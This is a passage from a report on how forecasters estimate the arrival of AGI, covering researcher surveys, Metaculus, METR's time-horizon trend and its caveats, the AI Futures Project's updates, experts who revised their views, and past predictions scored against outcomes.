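| Follow a new film, including its jokes and twists | Uncertain, since it requires understanding long video as well as dialogue |
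| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Probably close, since a whole novel fits into a model's context |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Uncertain, since leading models still guess when they don't know |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are simpler than most commercial ones |
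| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Fairly close, since software can check whether a case exists |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Uncertain, since models complete day-long software tasks but not reliably |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Doubtful, with no automatic grader |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Doubtful, for the same reason |
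| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Arguable, because of the mathematical proofs |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Close, although success means 20 papers out of 20 |

The uncertainty about invented facts is real. In a November test by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly.

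Even if AI manages the seven more ordinary tasks, Brundage needs one of the other three: the books, the screenplays or the scientific discoveries. The discoveries have become his best chance. The judges would have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or of blowup counts as a scientific discovery, and whether AI made it "with little or no human involvement", as the bet requires. The dispute over who had the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof could affect that second decision.

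### Separating transfer from extra training

A high score on open-ended work would not by itself prove that success on checkable problems carries over, because developers may have trained the model directly on open-ended work. Outsiders need to know what kinds of graded tasks the model practiced on, and they need a human comparison, which the six-day study lacked.

With some changes, the study's method could provide both. Organisers would collect several dozen unpublished research questions and give each one to an agent and to a capable researcher new to the problem, with equal time. Experts would grade the resulting papers without knowing who wrote them, and check a few years later which findings had proved useful. The test would be most informative for agents whose developers had used reinforcement learning only on mathematics, code and other checkable tasks. If these agents' papers matched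 the researchers', and kept improving as the agents got better at mathematics, the skills would have carried over. If agents caught up only after practice on expert-graded research, that would show they can learn judgement, but developers would have to teach it separately, perhaps one profession at a time.

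## How forecasters judge the distance

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do everything people can do range from the next few years to the next century. Forecasters have four main methods. In surveys, large numbers of AI researchers answer the same questions. Forecasting platforms and panels combine predictions that people can revise and that can later be checked for accuracy. Extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. Individual experts weigh the evidence they find convincing and name a date.

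### What researchers told surveys

For his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the writer Martin Ford asked 23 leading figures in AI when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen gave a year, and the average was 2099. Only two let Ford print their names next to their guesses: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200. The average depends heavily on the most distant answers, and without Brooks's it would be 2093.

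The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people, all of them authors at leading machine-learning conferences. One version of its main question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply. These are the years in which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance:

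| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes the forecast date 69 to 104 years later. Logically, it shouldn't be later, because an occupation consists of tasks. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The version about occupations first asked about particular jobs and which would be among the last to be automated, which probably brought difficult cases to mind. People who name the year in which the chance reaches 50% also tend to give earlier dates than people who estimate the chance for a given year.

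Differences this large suggest that many respondents had no settled forecast before taking the survey. The changes over time are more informative. The predicted date for tasks hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then came 13 years closer in about one year, during which ChatGPT was released.

Of the 475 respondents in the AAAI's 2025 report, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This is strong evidence of what the field believed about those approaches, but the question did not cover when AGI would arrive. A respondent who regarded reasoning models or continual learning as new approaches could have agreed with the majority and still expected AGI by 2030.

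### Platforms and panels

Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus, which scores it once the outcome is known. According to *AGI Timelines*, the median forecast for AGI in February 2026 was 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. In 2020 the median was 2060. By Metaculus's unusual standard for this question, a single system has to pass a long Turing test, do well on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. Even a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not count if it couldn't control a robot. A question about "weakly general" AI, which requires no robot, had a median of about 2027.

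A good forecaster's estimate should be about as likely to move to a later date as to an earlier one, because it should already account for any foreseeable change. A shift of 29 years in one direction therefore suggests that the earlier forecasts were too cautious, although real surprises can also produce large shifts.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, runs a panel of several hundred experts. In its first results, from November 2025, the experts on average gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and compressing years of research into days or weeks. They gave 28% to a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant, which leaves about half for something in between. These results came before the mathematical proofs of 2026.

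### METR's time horizon

Forecasters most often extrapolate METR's trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), at METR, helped introduce the measure in a paper that put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

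METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes an average of their successful times. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

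Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long it can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. The tasks also have to be coherent pieces of work, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

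In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

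### From 27 hours to a working year

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the time until it reaches a given length is

months = 3.6 × log₂(target length / 27 hours)

Working month: 3.6 × log₂(167 / 27) = 3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5 months

Working year: 3.6 × log₂(2,000 / 27) = 3.6 × 6.21 ≈ 22 months

Models would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by about September 2027, and at year-long tasks by the autumn of 2028. At the older rate, with task length doubling every seven months, they would take about 18 months to reach month-long tasks and about 43 months to reach year-long ones.

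This calculation leaves out a great deal:

- Half the attempts fail. With β = 0.8, a value chosen for illustration, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about five hours, and a 99% chance on tasks of about five minutes.
- The tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, and software can usually score them. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole.
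- The people METR timed were new to each task. An experienced employee who already knows the project would often be faster, so a "month-long" task may be less than a month of that employee's work.
- Long tasks are scarce. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest, as METR (2026) acknowledged.
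- Changes in the task set can change the trend. METR added tasks again in November because its previous set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.
- Multiplying the length by ten doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

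Fithian's result makes some of the early progress less impressive, but it doesn't imply that progress will slow now, because difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Nobody has yet measured tasks that take a year.

Errors in the length of the horizon have a fairly small effect on the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would shift the dates by only 3.6 × log₂(2.3) ≈ 4.3 months. The doubling time matters much more, but it changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

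It is also unclear how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as AGI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often post the graph to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which a set of software tasks cannot show by itself.

### The same models at work

OpenAI has published data on its own research that can be used to check METR's 27-hour figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If METR's 27 hours applied to this work, the curve above would predict success on about 85% of three-hour tasks. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

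So OpenAI's 50% horizon on everyday research is probably closer to three hours than to 27. A horizon nine times shorter would delay the extrapolated dates by only about 11 months if it also doubled every 3.6 months, so whether it doubles that quickly matters more than how short it is now.

Ramez Naam thinks the horizon grows much more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that, for the same models, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also calculates that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. His article gives an even larger ratio, 133, but this is less convincing because it assumes an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, about the length METR measured in November at only 50% success.

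Naam discusses two further objections, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Four months is also a short period for estimating a trend. Even so, his comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the rate at which AI is learning to do whole jobs.

### A forecast of 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts some of the earliest dates for AGI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time for AI time horizons to four months. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought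 an automated coder would need from three years to one, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months at that rate.

By August the group trusted this method less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

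Then METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their forecast sharply. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

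Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In November, they all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. A company that had one would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

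The group tried several methods. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave the end of 2027 or earlier, Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gave late 2027, and employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Several also depend on models improving in research judgement, and that improvement has been uneven in outside tests.

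Under their August model, even the most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. The model may have been wrong, as they concluded, but the surprise is also a reason to doubt the new estimate. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

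### People who changed their minds

Chollet has long doubted that larger models would lead to general intelligence. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes his argument that scaling alone had reached its limit and that AI needed to adapt to new problems. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. After GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast forward again, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

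He didn't have to abandon his theory to do this, since Astra had shown the kind of adaptation he was asking for. Astra's results on other measures were mixed. Pixel Magazine notes that Epoch AI's index ranked the model clearly first, while Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as its predecessor.

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in November. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. This is a large change for someone who had emphasised that models don't learn on the job. His new forecast depends on AI research yielding to the same methods as mathematics.

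Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla scaling formula, still expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu had argued on the same podcast that AGI was 30 years away. They doubted that AI could speed up research as much as others expected, because research also needs experiments and computing power.

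Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He was estimating a risk, not a date for AGI, but such a takeover would require extremely capable AI by then. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected. In 2023 he had already abandoned his earlier view that it was 30 to 50 years away or more.

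Marcus didn't change his mind. On the day of Astra's release, he still expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reviews the evidence that moved forecasts that year. It covers the rapid growth in AI companies' revenue, METR's graph and OpenAI's mathematical breakthrough. But it also notes that AI still had difficulty running a business and that longer reasoning had brought smaller gains than many had believed.

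### Why the dates differ

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A company could replace its AI researchers with AI that can't repair a sink, so a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is compatible with a forecast of full automation in 2040. Brockman's "AGI era" can't be scored because, as Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, it was a claim about how people will one day look back on Astra, not that the model had passed a test.

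But definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, while Erdil puts the chance of an explosion that would lead to similar abilities before 2029 at only about 20%. Forecasters also differ in how much weight they give to abilities that models still lack, such as continual learning and good judgement about research. Those who extrapolate a trend usually assume that these will improve along with everything else, while those who think they need separate discoveries have to add time for each and can't read the amount from a graph.

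The largest differences come from the expected speed of AI-led research. Suppose the remaining work would take 14 years at the historical pace, which would mean AGI at the end of 2040. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the speed then stays the same, the work takes 14 / 1.7 ≈ 8.2 years, until early 2035. If the speed starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, the work done after T years is

1.7 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

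which reaches 14 after about 2.7 years, in the autumn of 2029. Three people can therefore agree completely about what is missing and still disagree by 11 years. For such forecasts, it matters less how capable today's models are than whether faster research keeps making research faster.

The companies expect AI research to speed up considerably. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern" on time and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much as measures such as the amount of code written. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in November that AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發*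 (2026). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that faster AI research would change the world as quickly as it changed the models.

### Which forecasts were wrong

Nobody can yet score the dates for AGI, but some narrower predictions have come due:

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016: fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | about 2022 | no robot could do it by then |
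| Same survey: write a good high-school history essay | about 2026 | language models could by about 2023 |
| Same survey: match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | a DeepSeek model beat the best human score in 2025 |
| Hinton, 2016: do better than radiologists | within five years | hospitals still relied on radiologists in 2021 |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance from the best general forecasters, 8.6% from AI experts | two companies' models did it in July 2025 |

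The researchers surveyed in 2016 also thought their own job would take nearly 90 years to automate, much longer than a surgeon's.

Recent forecasts have predicted both too much progress and too little. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. By November 2026, however, they calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

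Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. But METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because the new tasks are harder and the 12-hour estimate had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Still, it shows how easily forecasters can overcorrect after a few months of striking progress.

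Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on exam-like work in language, mathematics and code, and overestimated progress on physical skills and whole professions. METR's tasks resemble the first kind of work, but people often use them to make predictions about whole professions.
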